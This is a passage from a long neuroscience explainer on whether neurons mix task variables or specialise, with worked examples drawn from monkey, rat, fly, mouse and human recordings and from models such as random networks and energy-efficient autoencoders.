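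### Testing a random network against prefrontal recordings

If random wiring fully explained mixing, a randomly wired model should mix about as much as real neurons do. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, using the prefrontal recordings from the task with four objects and two memory tests. They analysed the last 900 milliseconds of the second delay in the 90 neurons that fired enough and had enough trials.

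In their analysis, a neuron counts as "pure" if any variable has a separate effect on its firing and as "mixed" if any combination of variables does, so one neuron can be both. By this definition, 77 neurons were pure and 46 were mixed, and all but one of the mixed neurons were also pure. The type of test affected 59 neurons, more than either object did. But the monkeys did not strictly need to remember the test type, because what appeared on the screen next would show them which test they were taking.

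Each cell in the model's input layer signals one value of one variable, such as object C in first place. The input cells connect at random to 90 output cells, much as in Rosenblatt's random layer. Each input cell has a one in four chance of connecting to each output cell, and the strength of each connection is random. An output cell's firing rises along an S-shaped curve as its total input grows. Lindsay and colleagues matched the model's noise to the variability of the real neurons, because noise affects how many cells pass a statistical test for selectivity.

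With a threshold that gave the right number of "pure" cells, the random model had too few mixed ones, and its firing was too even across the 24 conditions. Raising the threshold produced more mixing but also made every cell "pure". The real neurons' preferences clustered mildly, which the model could not reproduce at any threshold. The team varied the spread of the weights, the number of input cells and the chance of a connection, but found no setting that matched all the measurements.

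The toy neuron helps to explain the shortage. Noise in a neuron's input has the same effect as moving its threshold up and down from trial to trial. If the threshold is centered in the range that produces nonlinear mixing, the mixing persists as long as the movement stays within a width of x. For pure selectivity, the corresponding width is y − x. Pure selectivity is therefore more robust to noise whenever y is more than twice x. Lindsay and colleagues calculate that this is true of 59 percent of cells with normally distributed weights.

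They then added a simple form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The model used an input's strength as a stand-in for joint activity, because a strong input is more likely to make the cell fire. At each step, the model increased the weights from a cell's strongest groups of inputs by 20 percent, then rescaled all of the cell's weights to keep their total constant.

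Applying one such step to the toy neuron's two strongest inputs changes its weights from 2, 5, 1 and 5 to about 1.7, 5.2, 0.9 and 5.2. The smaller difference, x, grows from 3 to about 3.5, while y grows only from 4 to 4.3. Nonlinear mixing now tolerates more noise, and pure selectivity tolerates slightly less. In the full model, many cells had been too noisy to pass the test for mixing, and learning allowed them to pass it.

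The model matched the monkey data best after six steps in which each cell strengthened its three strongest groups of inputs. It then had about the right amount of mixing and clustering, and a linear readout of its activity was much better at judging whether two objects were the same or different. When another version of the rule made each cell strengthen inputs from different variables, the share of mixed neurons rose close to 100 percent, well above the share in the monkeys. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' share may be lower because such a rule is too hard for real cells to carry out, or because a population less committed to one task stays more flexible.

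The comparison shows that this particular random network is not enough. It doesn't show that Hebbian learning happened in the monkeys, because only the model was recorded learning, while the monkeys already knew the task when their cells were recorded. The learning rule also adds two adjustable quantities, which would improve the fit of almost any model. The model also assumes that the input cells were otherwise unmixed. If the cells that supply the prefrontal cortex already mix the task variables, a random network could start with more mixing. Lindsay and colleagues doubt that extra random layers would solve the problem, since such layers would tend to erase the many separate effects in the data, but they had tested this only in preliminary simulations.

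### Mixed solutions outnumber pure ones

Learning can also produce mixing that does nothing for the task. Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 1,000 interconnected units to keep running totals of several unrelated signals. At each step, the correct total for a signal was

new total = γ · (old total + s · input)

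where s sets the scale and γ is slightly below 1, so that old inputs gradually fade. Each output reported one total, so the network never had to combine signals. But every signal reached every unit through random weights, and every output read from every unit.

After training, each unit carried information about all the totals. In networks whose units are silent below zero and respond in proportion above it, a unit's activity was a weighted sum of the totals, cut off at zero. With two totals, the two weights define a direction on a circle, and the units' directions were spread evenly around it. A pure unit, which responds to only one total, points along one of the two axes. With an even spread, only 11 percent of units lie within 5 degrees of an axis, compared with about 1 percent for three totals and 0.1 percent for four. A network made up entirely of pure units is therefore an extremely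 rare solution, and nothing in training favored it. Some polysemantic units in artificial networks may arise by chance in a similar way.

Fanthomme and Monasson removed the mixing by giving each signal its own set of units for both input and output. The network then divided into separate populations that each kept one total, and it learned about as quickly and performed about as well as before. When they let the sets overlap slightly, only the shared units mixed the signals. This is strong evidence that the layout of the connections caused the mixing in these networks. The mixing also didn't add extra dimensions. Before the cut-off at zero, the units' inputs stayed close to two directions for two signals and three for three.

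Other factors matter besides the number of available solutions. When the researchers used units with an S-shaped response, the directions bunched up around the axes, which counting solutions can't easily explain. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds that, in a model network that recalls a stimulus, keeping the connections weak favours a solution along a single direction, while keeping activity low favours one spread over many directions. The need to resist noise limits how low the activity can go. Real neurons need resources for both connections and spikes, so evolution or learning may have favoured some of the possible solutions over others.

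### Circuits that look built for random mixing

In the cortex, it is hard to distinguish random wiring from wiring that follows rules nobody has worked out. The case for randomness is stronger in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that stores memories of smells. A fruit fly's sense of smell has 58 input channels, according to *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, which compares wiring maps of fly brains. Projection neurons carry signals from these channels to roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each Kenyon cell receives input from about seven projection neurons. Projection neurons respond to many odours, and do so in much the same way in every fly, whereas Kenyon cells respond to few odours and their responses differ from fly to fly, as we would expect if their inputs were random.

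The input layer of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, is organized similarly on a much larger scale. Its granule cells make up more than half of the neurons in the human brain, but each has only about four inputs. The Purkinje cells that receive their output have more than 100,000 inputs each.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, asked why the mixing cells have so few inputs. Part of the answer comes from counting. The table assumes 2,000 cells, each with inputs drawn at random from 58 channels.

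| Inputs per cell | Possible combinations | Expected pairs of cells with identical inputs | Average share of inputs that two cells have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 34,466 | 2% |
| 3 | 30,856 | 65 | 5% |
| 5 | about 4.6 million | 0.4 | 9% |
| 7 | about 301 million | 0.007 | 12% |
| 29 | about 30 quadrillion | almost 0 | 50% |

If each cell had only one input, most cells would duplicate others. With seven inputs each, almost no duplicates remain, and adding more mainly makes the cells resemble one another, because any two share more of their inputs. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated the dimensionality of the activity by the participation ratio and found that it was highest at numbers of inputs close to those that anatomists observe in both Kenyon cells and granule cells. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* (Billings, Piasini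 and colleagues, 2014) supports few inputs on different grounds. In its models of the cerebellum, the range of input activity that networks could make sparse without losing information was widest when each neuron had few connections.

Cortical neurons don't fit this optimum because they have thousands of inputs. According to Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, having many inputs becomes an advantage when a teaching signal adjusts their strengths, so we should not expect cortical wiring to stay random even if it starts that way.

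Even the mushroom body's wiring is not entirely random. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, tested the random-wiring hypothesis and found structure in how Kenyon cells sample their inputs. The fly also regulates how many inputs each cell mixes. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that changing the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells barely changed the number of inputs per Kenyon cell, which suggests that the Kenyon cells themselves set this number. *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance* reports that Kenyon cells with more inputs have weaker connections, with about 6 to 15 percent fewer synapses (points of contact) per connection for every additional input. Development seems to control the number of inputs quite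 closely but to leave much of the choice of inputs to chance.

### Mixing inside a single neuron

The models described so far add up all of a neuron's inputs in one place. In a real neuron, several inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can trigger an electrical spike or a chemical reaction there, and so have a larger effect than they would if they were far apart. This gives a neuron another way to respond to combinations of inputs, but it seems to require the right inputs to be next to each other.

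Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, calculated how often this would happen by luck. Suppose that M groups of N neurons each signal a different thing, that any neuron connects to a given target cell with probability p, and that the cell's dendrites have a total length L. The average number of inputs from one group to a stretch of length Z is

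ν = p · N · Z / L

The probability that the stretch receives at least one input from every group is then (1 − e^−ν)^M. Since the cell has many such stretches, the probability that at least one of them qualifies is

1 − [1 − (1 − e^−ν)^M]^κ

where κ is the effective number of stretches. It lies between L/Z, if the stretches don't overlap, and L divided by the distance between synapses, if a new stretch can start at every synapse.

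For cortex, the calculation uses a p of 0.2. With groups of 100 neurons, 10 millimetres of dendrite, stretches of 10 micrometres and a synapse every half micrometre, ν is 0.02 and κ is between 1,000 and 20,000. Among 100,000 target cells, the formula gives about 770 to 14,400 where three groups meet, 15 to 307 where four meet, and at most about six where five meet. Random wiring therefore provides some cells for almost any combination of three or four groups, without any rule to bring the inputs together.

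Somashekar and Bhalla found that clustered inputs change the cell's firing only if the dendrites amplify them strongly and unrelated activity is low. In their figures for slow chemical mechanisms in cortex, each input neuron fires once every ten seconds and the dendrite sums its inputs over two seconds, so three or four of the 20 synapses in an average stretch will be active by chance. With a mechanism that sums over a fifth of a second, only about 0.4 synapses would be active by chance.

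Learning could make better use of the same mechanisms. In *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025) simulated a single neuron from the striatum, a deep brain region important for learning from reward. Using a rule that depends on local calcium and dopamine, the simulated neuron learned to respond to particular combinations of features that a weighted sum could not separate.

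Evidence from animals that have to infer a rule is recent. In October 2026, Ninglong Xu's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a study of the mouse auditory cortex in *Science*. Mice heard sounds and chose left or right to report whether each was high or low in pitch. The boundary between high and low moved without warning, so the mice had to infer the current rule from their rewards. *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, the 2025 preprint of this work, describes microscope recordings of activity in the dendrites and cell bodies of the same neurons. These neurons are in layer 5 of the cortex and send its output to other parts of the brain. Their apical dendrites, the branches that reach towards the brain's surface, mainly carried information about the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell bodies mainly carried information about the sound.

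The mouse's choice was present in both the apical dendrites and the cell bodies. To find out whether the dendrites contributed to the choice signal in the cell bodies, the researchers used light to activate a type of cell that inhibits apical dendrites. The signal in the cell bodies became much weaker. Xu told China Science Daily that when both signals were present, the output was far greater than their linear sum (Zheng, 2026, *Chinese scientists crack the "microscopic code" of the brain's decisions*).

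This is the most direct evidence that a single neuron can combine an inferred rule with a sensation during a decision, but it is weaker evidence that the dendrites' own nonlinearity is necessary. A neuron could solve this task with just a sum and a threshold, by subtracting the boundary from the pitch and firing if the result is above zero. An ordinary firing threshold can also make the response to two inputs exceed the sum of the separate responses. The inhibition shows that the dendrites contribute to the output, but not which of these operations they perform. Some of the effect could also come through neighbouring neurons. In The Transmitter's *dendrites compute independently of cell body*, the neuroscientist Girardeau similarly cautions that what looks like a dendrite's own computation in recordings from the hippocampus might come from the surrounding network.

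The role of dendrites may also depend on the brain area. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* reports that inhibiting the outermost dendrites in a frontal brain area made it harder for mice to relearn after a rule switch, but did not affect what they had already learned.

### Origin and use

Mixing can begin by chance and still be useful. Flies depend on the mushroom body to form and recall memories of odours, even though much of its wiring looks random. Rigotti and colleagues found weaker nonlinear responses on error trials, which is evidence about whether mixing is used, regardless of how it arose. But a theory of why mixing would be useful doesn't show that evolution or learning created it for that reason.

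If random wiring alone determined how much neurons mix, training on a task should barely change it. But Lindsay and colleagues' model predicts that nonlinear mixing increases as an animal learns, while separate effects become slightly less common. They cite an earlier prefrontal study in which the share of neurons with separate effects fell significantly after training, and recordings from the hippocampus in which mixing increased and separate effects declined slightly.

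Another experiment only partly fits the model. After training, a decoder using prefrontal activity was much more accurate at detecting whether two stimuli matched, which depends on their combination, but slightly less accurate at identifying the stimuli themselves. In the model, by contrast, learning improved the decoding of both single variables and combinations.

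## The view that neurons specialise in single variables

If random wiring alone produces mixing, neurons that respond to one variable should be rare. Some researchers think they are common, and that experimenters have mistaken them for mixed neurons by testing the wrong variables. Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, where damage impairs decision-making. "What people found was a mess," the neuroscientist Adam Kepecs said of earlier recordings there, in Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019).

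In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), from Kepecs's laboratory, propose that frontal neurons, like those in sensory areas, form "a sparse and overcomplete representation of features relevant to the region's function". Sparse means that few neurons are active at a time, and overcomplete means that there are more kinds of neuron than the minimum needed to describe the features. Where neurons in the visual cortex represent features such as edges, those in the orbitofrontal cortex would represent parts of the animal's own decision, such as how sure it is. The paper rejects the idea that frontal neurons mix variables at random, so that only the activity of the whole population makes sense.

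### Weighing a smell against a reward

Hirokawa and colleagues trained rats on a task that combines perception with value. A rat put its nose in a central port and smelled a mixture of two odours. It got water for going left if odour A was stronger or right if odour B was stronger, and nothing for a wrong choice. One side gave more water than the other, and the larger reward switched sides every 80 trials.

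Doshisha University's *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路を特定* (2019), a press release from Hirokawa's institution, explains that the best strategy is to follow the odour when sure and pick the side with the larger reward when unsure. Suppose the larger reward is on the right and is twice the smaller one. A rat that is 60 percent sure odour A is stronger can expect 0.6 small rewards from going left and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from going right, so it should go right. If it is 80 percent sure, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4, so it should go left. This expected reward, which combines confidence with reward size, is the "integrated value" of an option.

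Experimenters can't observe a rat's confidence directly, so the team used a mathematical model of choice to predict how it should vary with things they could observe. In a simple model of this kind, the rat perceives the difference between the two odours plus some random noise. It goes left if the result is above zero and right if it is below, and its confidence increases with the distance from zero. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference is 0.5 for a hard mixture and 1.5 for an easy one. On correct choices, the average distance from zero is 1.01 for the hard mixture and 1.64 for the easy one. On wrong choices, it is 0.64 for the hard mixture and 0.44 for the easy one. Confidence in errors falls as the mixture gets easier because the noise has to overcome a larger true difference and usually carries the perceived difference only slightly past zero.

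Many orbitofrontal neurons matched this distinctive pattern, some by firing more as confidence rose and others by firing less. *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2020) reports that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex signal confidence across different senses and support several confidence-guided behaviours, so the signal is not specific to smells.

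An experimenter who described the same neuron by the difficulty of the mixture and the correctness of the choice would classify it as nonlinear mixed. If its firing rate followed the distances above, a correct choice would add 0.37 for hard mixtures and 1.20 for easy ones, so g would be about 0.83. A neuron for integrated value multiplies confidence by reward size, so it would also count as nonlinear mixed if those were the variables. The disagreement is therefore partly about which variables to use, as with the cell that responds to spoken and written praise. But the variables of the choice model have an independent justification, because a rat needs them to earn as much water as possible.

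### Finding groups before naming them

With enough candidate variables, an analyst can find one that fits almost any neuron. Hirokawa and colleagues guarded against this by grouping the neurons before applying the choice model. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) describe the steps in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* and compare them with their own method. The rat data covered 42 conditions, which Hirokawa's team compressed to 21 dimensions by principal component analysis. They then used spectral clustering, which groups neurons by how similar their response profiles are, and chose nine groups because that number was the most stable when they resampled the data.

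Each group's profile then turned out to match a variable in the choice model. An earlier version of the work, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2017), gives reward size, confidence and integrated value as examples, and the university's press release adds reward history.

If the neurons in each group differed only in the strength of their responses, nine groups could span at most nine dimensions of activity space, while 42 conditions can span 41. That would seriously limit what a linear readout could do. The 21 dimensions that the team kept before clustering suggest that neurons vary within their groups, although some of that variation must be noise. A neuron can belong clearly to one group and still respond more weakly to other things, and a readout might be able to use those weaker responses.

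The team also tested whether the groups had an anatomical basis. They used engineered viruses to add light sensitivity to neurons whose axons reach the striatum, so that they could recognise these cells in their recordings. These neurons carried integrated value, and they fired more when the expected reward was low. The signal lasted until the next trial began, which could help the rat use the result of one choice in making the next. "There might be an anatomical logic that's part of this functional logic," Kepecs told Medical Xpress. The experiment identified only one output route, though, and the other groups may not correspond to any anatomical type.

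### Monkeys choosing between juices

Onken and colleagues looked for groups among 1,008 orbitofrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two juices offered in different amounts and chose one with an eye movement. The same laboratory had already concluded that neurons in this area encode four variables: the offered value of juice A, the offered value of juice B, the value of the chosen juice, and which juice the monkey chose. Adding a second variable seldom significantly improved the description of a neuron's response.

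Their other argument was less secure. For each neuron, they compared how well two of the variables explained its response. Relatively few neurons were explained equally well by both variables, and they took this as a sign of separate groups. Onken and colleagues use artificial data to show that this test can find two groups where there is one continuous band of neurons, and can also miss groups that exist.

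The new method starts without any variables. It plots each neuron as a point in a space with one axis for each type of trial, nine or ten in all. (This reverses activity space, where each neuron is an axis.) The researchers subtracted each neuron's average firing rate and rescaled the result, leaving only the shape of the response. A neuron that fires at 5, 10 and 15 spikes per second in three types of trial lands on the same point as one that fires at 10, 20 and 30, while a neuron that fires at 15, 10 and 5 lands on the opposite point. Because neurons can signal a value by firing less, the researchers also added the mirror image of every point, so each variable should normally produce two clusters.

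One algorithm grouped the points only by how close they were to each other. Another assigned each point to the nearest variable in a chosen set. The researchers searched ten candidate variables for the set that gave the closest match to the first algorithm's grouping. The clusters were clear, and they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the responses among neurons. In a separate test of whether neurons bunch together, the angles between neighbouring neurons were about a third as wide as expected for random points.

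It was harder to identify what the groups encode. The best agreement came with four clusters and two variables, the value of juice A when chosen and the value of juice B when chosen, leaving aside a peak at two clusters that the mirroring produces. Neither variable is among the laboratory's original four, which the algorithm selected only when the researchers asked for four variables. Onken and colleagues explain that the method favours small numbers of clusters and that the variables are correlated in this task. They consider the selections consistent. The sets of three, four and five variables do build on one another, but none of them contains the best-scoring pair. The evidence that the neurons form groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of variables. The researchers also analysed each period of the trial separately, so the result does not show that a neuron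 stays in the same group throughout the trial.

### Groups without pure neurons

A population has a categorical representation when its neurons fall into distinct groups, with similar response profiles within each group. Onken and colleagues stress that this differs from pure selectivity, which is a property of single cells. For example, if half of the neurons signal the sum of the two offers and the other half signal the difference, the population has two distinct groups, but every neuron mixes the offers.

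Value itself is a mixture. Onken and colleagues give the approximate value of a quantity q of apple juice, received with probability p after a delay t, as

value = ρ · q · p^α · e^(−t/τ)

where ρ is how much the animal likes apple juice, α reflects its attitude to risk and τ its patience. A neuron that encodes this value responds nonlinearly to the amount, the probability and the delay together, so an experimenter who varies those three things will find nonlinear mixed selectivity. But the theory of Rigotti, Fusi and Miller also needs different neurons to mix the variables differently, and this is where it conflicts with a population made of a few groups.

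The choice of variables also affects whether groups of neurons are visible. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the monkey orbitofrontal cortex has no categories of neurons. In their experiment, monkeys chose between two gambles, one of which revealed its outcome soon after the choice and the other only at the end of the trial. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron responded to the stakes and to the early information, and found no clusters along those two axes. Onken and colleagues reply that the gambles had different colours, so some neurons may have encoded the value of one colour and some the value of the other. If so, the two groups would overlap when plotted against stakes and information. Blanchard and colleagues could therefore have missed groups, though this argument doesn't establish that any existed.

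Work in mice suggests that some conclusions about the orbitofrontal cortex don't depend on whether each neuron encodes a single variable. A study by the same laboratory had assumed that each does, and found that different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption and let a regression select the smallest set of variables that explained each neuron. The organisation by layer did not depend on the assumption, so a circuit can have an orderly layout even if its neurons mix variables.

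Onken and colleagues think the orbitofrontal cortex may differ from other prefrontal areas, where several studies have found no categories. Posani, Wang and colleagues examined 43 regions in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* and found that selectivity was categorical across the whole cortex but rarely within a single region.

### Five groups in another rat task

A later study of the rat orbitofrontal cortex found that neurons fell into groups, but also found signs of mixed selectivity. In *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*, Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021) analysed 659 neurons from three rats that chose between a guaranteed and a risky reward. The rate of clicks from each side signalled how much water was on offer there, and the number of light flashes signalled how likely the water was.

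The researchers grouped the neurons by the time course of their average activity, ignoring what happened on individual trials. They then regrouped them by their responses to choices, outcomes and rewards, as Hirokawa and colleagues had done. Each method gave five groups, and two of the groups contained largely the same neurons both times, with overlaps of 66 and 70 percent.

The number five is less certain than this agreement suggests. Hocker and colleagues chose it with the gap statistic, which measures how much more each added cluster improves the fit than it would in data with no clusters. A second measure was inconclusive, and a third was consistent with a wide range of numbers. When they tested the second measure on artificial data with five clusters, it found two. Hirokawa and colleagues may have found nine groups because of differences in statistics or timing. They measured responses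 between the choice and its outcome, an interval that did not exist in Hocker and colleagues' task.

Neurons in all five groups carried signals about the previous outcome, the current choice and the current reward, and weak signals about the clicks and flashes. The third group was the only one in which information about the previous outcome returned just before the rat chose. This information extended back only one trial. The third group also had the strongest signal about the current reward.

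This group also resembled the striatum-projecting neurons of Hirokawa and colleagues. In both, activity between trials was higher after a smaller reward and stayed higher until the next trial started. The match is informative because the tasks and animals were different, but it is qualitative, and Hocker and colleagues did not trace where their neurons sent their axons. They suggest that the third group might explain why the rats took more risks after a risky choice had paid off. An earlier experiment removed this habit by disrupting the whole area with light, so the group's own role is untested.

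Hocker and colleagues infer from the spread of information across groups that single neurons probably have mixed selectivity, but they did not test this formally. A group average could also look mixed if each neuron responded to only one variable but that variable differed between neurons. Another of their analyses gives more direct evidence, because it found that the firing of 180 neurons, or 27 percent, depended significantly on both the current and previous outcomes in the second after a reward. These mixed-selectivity neurons did not belong mainly to any one group.

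The brain also does not need specialised neurons to keep these quantities apart. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) found separate directions for value and choice in the activity of monkey neurons. A readout can follow one direction and ignore the other, even if every neuron contributes to both.

### Neurons for one person or place

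The most striking examples of specialised neurons are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala. The recordings come from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 that some of these neurons respond to very different pictures of one person or place, and even to the written name. The most famous example is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes such cells as building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of particular events.

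Most selective cells do not meet the full definition. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events* (2026), 314 recorded units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name.

If such a neuron signals a person regardless of circumstances, its response should be the same in different stories about that person. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine patients in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*. They showed each patient more than 100 pictures and picked two people or places that activated different neurons. The patient then learned four short stories, two for each. One story began at Christmas, moved to the Iguazu Falls and ended in a chat with Jackie Chan about a colourful shirt.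 Afterwards, the patient saw each story's opening picture and had to retell the rest.

Of 737 recorded units, 33 responded more to one of the chosen people or places while the patient was learning. For 32 of them, the response did not differ significantly between the two stories. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 during recall, when the patient was not looking at the person's picture. Sixteen of those still distinguished the two people or places, and none distinguished the stories. During learning, a decoder using all the units recorded in a session identified the person or place with 84 percent accuracy, but the story with only 46 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent.

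Patients nevertheless remembered which story was which. Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain stores a meeting by activating the neurons for the person together with the neurons for the place, so no cell has to represent the combination. This would be efficient, since the same cells could be used for many stories, and it would help people apply what they know about someone in new circumstances. In rodents and monkeys, by contrast, hippocampal neurons commonly change their responses with the surroundings or the task.

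The study could have missed cells for particular combinations if they were rare. If one neuron in 10,000 responded to each story, the chance of finding any among 737 units and four stories would be only about one in four. The statistical test also seems to have been stricter than its 1 percent threshold implies. About seven of the 704 other units should have appeared to distinguish the stories by chance, but none did, so the test may have missed weak effects. However, a test designed to detect equal responses found them in at least 95 percent of the cases where the first test had found no difference.

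In other human recordings, however, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) report that what a neuron represents can change with the task (*Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*). The hippocampus also represented context in the inference task of Courellis and colleagues, where the context determined which response was correct for each image. In the stories, by contrast, the context did not change who Jackie Chan was. Context may affect these neurons mainly when it changes how the patient should respond to a stimulus, but nobody has tested this with the same cells in both kinds of task.

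### How a short list of pictures makes a neuron look selective

A neuron that responds to one picture out of 100 might also respond to many things that were not shown. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and a neuron responds to a fraction f of them that are unrelated to one another. If the researchers show n of the 10,000 at random, the neuron will respond to none with probability (1 − f)^n and to exactly one with probability n · f · (1 − f)^(n − 1). The table gives the results for 100 pictures.

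| Things the neuron responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance that it responds to none of the 100 pictures | Chance that it responds to exactly one, if it responds at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 58% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3% |

A neuron that responds to 50 unrelated things would therefore usually look like a specialist, if it responded at all during the experiment. The experiment can rule out neurons that respond to 5 percent of all things, but it can hardly distinguish a neuron that responds to one person from a neuron that responds to several dozen things. Researchers fill real screening lists with relatives, celebrities and landmarks, which are more likely to evoke a response than randomly chosen items, so the exact numbers differ but the problem remains.

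Silent neurons are also hard to interpret. The 2026 sleep study notes that any of its unresponsive units might have counted as a concept cell if the right concept had been tested. Showing the written name as well as the picture solves neither problem, because it confirms that a neuron responds to a concept but doesn't show how many other concepts it responds to.

### Cell types as a scaffold

In *Cognition and the single neuron*, Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022) try to reconcile specialised neurons with the population view, in which frontal cortex activity traces a path through activity space as a decision unfolds, and each neuron may respond to an arbitrary mixture of variables. The specialised view instead attributes the variety of responses to the variety of cell types, which differ in properties such as the genes they use and where they send their axons. Christensen and colleagues conjecture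 that the population's activity does follow such paths, but only within a "scaffold" of constraints from evolved cell types.

Two neurons are enough to show why a constraint on wiring matters. Let neuron 1 signal value and neuron 2 signal choice. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees makes neuron 1 signal their sum and neuron 2 their difference, and a linear readout that receives both neurons can still recover value by adding the two together. But if only neuron 1 sends an axon to the striatum, the rotation makes a great difference there. Before it, the striatum receives value. Afterwards it receives value and choice added together, with no way to separate them. Specialisation can therefore be useful when each part of the brain receives signals from only some of the neurons, even if the whole population would be equally informative without it. (Energy costs may provide a separate reason to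 specialise, depending on the range of values that the variables take.)

Studies of cell types in mice support parts of the proposal. *Pyramidal cell types drive functionally distinct cortical activity patterns during decision-making* (2023) compared two kinds of excitatory neuron in the frontal cortex. Those that send axons to the brainstem and other distant targets carried strong signals about the animal's choice, while those that connect mainly within the cortex and to the striatum carried almost none. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) linked functional groups of neurons to input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, so a neuron's role may depend on where it receives signals from as well as where it sends them.

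A neuron's inherited type can't determine everything it does. According to *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty in orbitofrontal but not secondary motor cortex* (2025), the share of orbitofrontal neurons that respond to choice, outcome and reward rises when the situation is more uncertain. The conjecture allows for this because a scaffold limits activity without fully determining it, but this also makes the conjecture hard to refute. It would be easier to test if it specified how well a neuron's type should predict its responses. Researchers could then record the same identified cells in several unrelated tasks and check whether neurons of one type still respond similarly when the task variables change.

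## The view that the range of the variables decides between mixing and specialising

Frontal recordings contain both specialised and mixed neurons, and most of the views described so far explain one kind better than the other. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived a rule for when to expect each. They assume that neurons carry their information using as little energy as possible. Whether they specialise or mix then depends on which values the variables can take together. If every extreme combination occurs, each neuron should respond to one variable, but if a large enough corner of the range of combinations never occurs, some neurons should respond to several.

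### A network that reproduces its inputs cheaply

The model is a linear autoencoder, a network that converts its inputs into the activity of a middle layer and then reconstructs the inputs from that activity. If s is the list of variables and z the list of firing rates, the network must satisfy

z = W_in · s + b_in

s = W_out · z + b_out

z ≥ 0

W_in and W_out hold the connection weights, and b_in and b_out are constants. There are more neurons than variables. Among all the networks that meet these conditions, Dorrell and colleagues look for the one with the smallest

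average of |z|² + λ · (|W_in|² + |W_out|²)

The first term is the sum of the squared firing rates, the second is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty on weights relative to the penalty on firing.

This argument depends mostly on the condition that firing rates can't be negative. Without it, rotating the activity so that every neuron mixed the variables would change neither the energy used nor what a readout could recover. With it, a neuron needs a baseline rate high enough to offset the lowest value that its inputs can produce, and it uses energy to maintain that baseline on every trial.

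### One mixed neuron against a pure pair

Take two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, that each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A mixed neuron fires at

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

Two pure neurons could carry each variable with the same strength:

z′ = w₁s₁ + b′

z″ = w₂s₂ + b″

The cheapest baselines are the smallest ones that keep every rate at or above zero, so

b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

b′ = −min(w₁s₁)

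b″ = −min(w₂s₂)

A neuron's average squared rate equals its variance plus the square of its average rate. Because the variables average zero, the average rate is just the baseline. And because they are uncorrelated, the mixed neuron's variance is the sum of the two pure neurons' variances. Those terms cancel in the comparison, and the mixed neuron uses less energy when

b² < b′² + b″²

If both weights are positive and both variables can be at their lowest together, then b = b′ + b″. Because b′ and b″ are positive, b² is larger than b′² + b″², so the pure pair is better. If the variables are never at their lowest together, b can be smaller, and the mixed neuron may be better.

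The table shows two invented schedules of 16 trials. In both, each variable is −1 in six trials, 0 in four and 1 in six, and the correlation between the variables is zero.

| s₁ | s₂ | Trials, all corners present | Trials, one corner missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

With both weights equal to 1, the energies are as follows.

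| | All corners present | One corner missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | −2 | −1 |
| Mixed neuron's baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed neuron's energy | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Pure pair's energy | 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 | 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 |

When all nine combinations occur and the variables are independent, the energies are the same as in the schedule with all corners.

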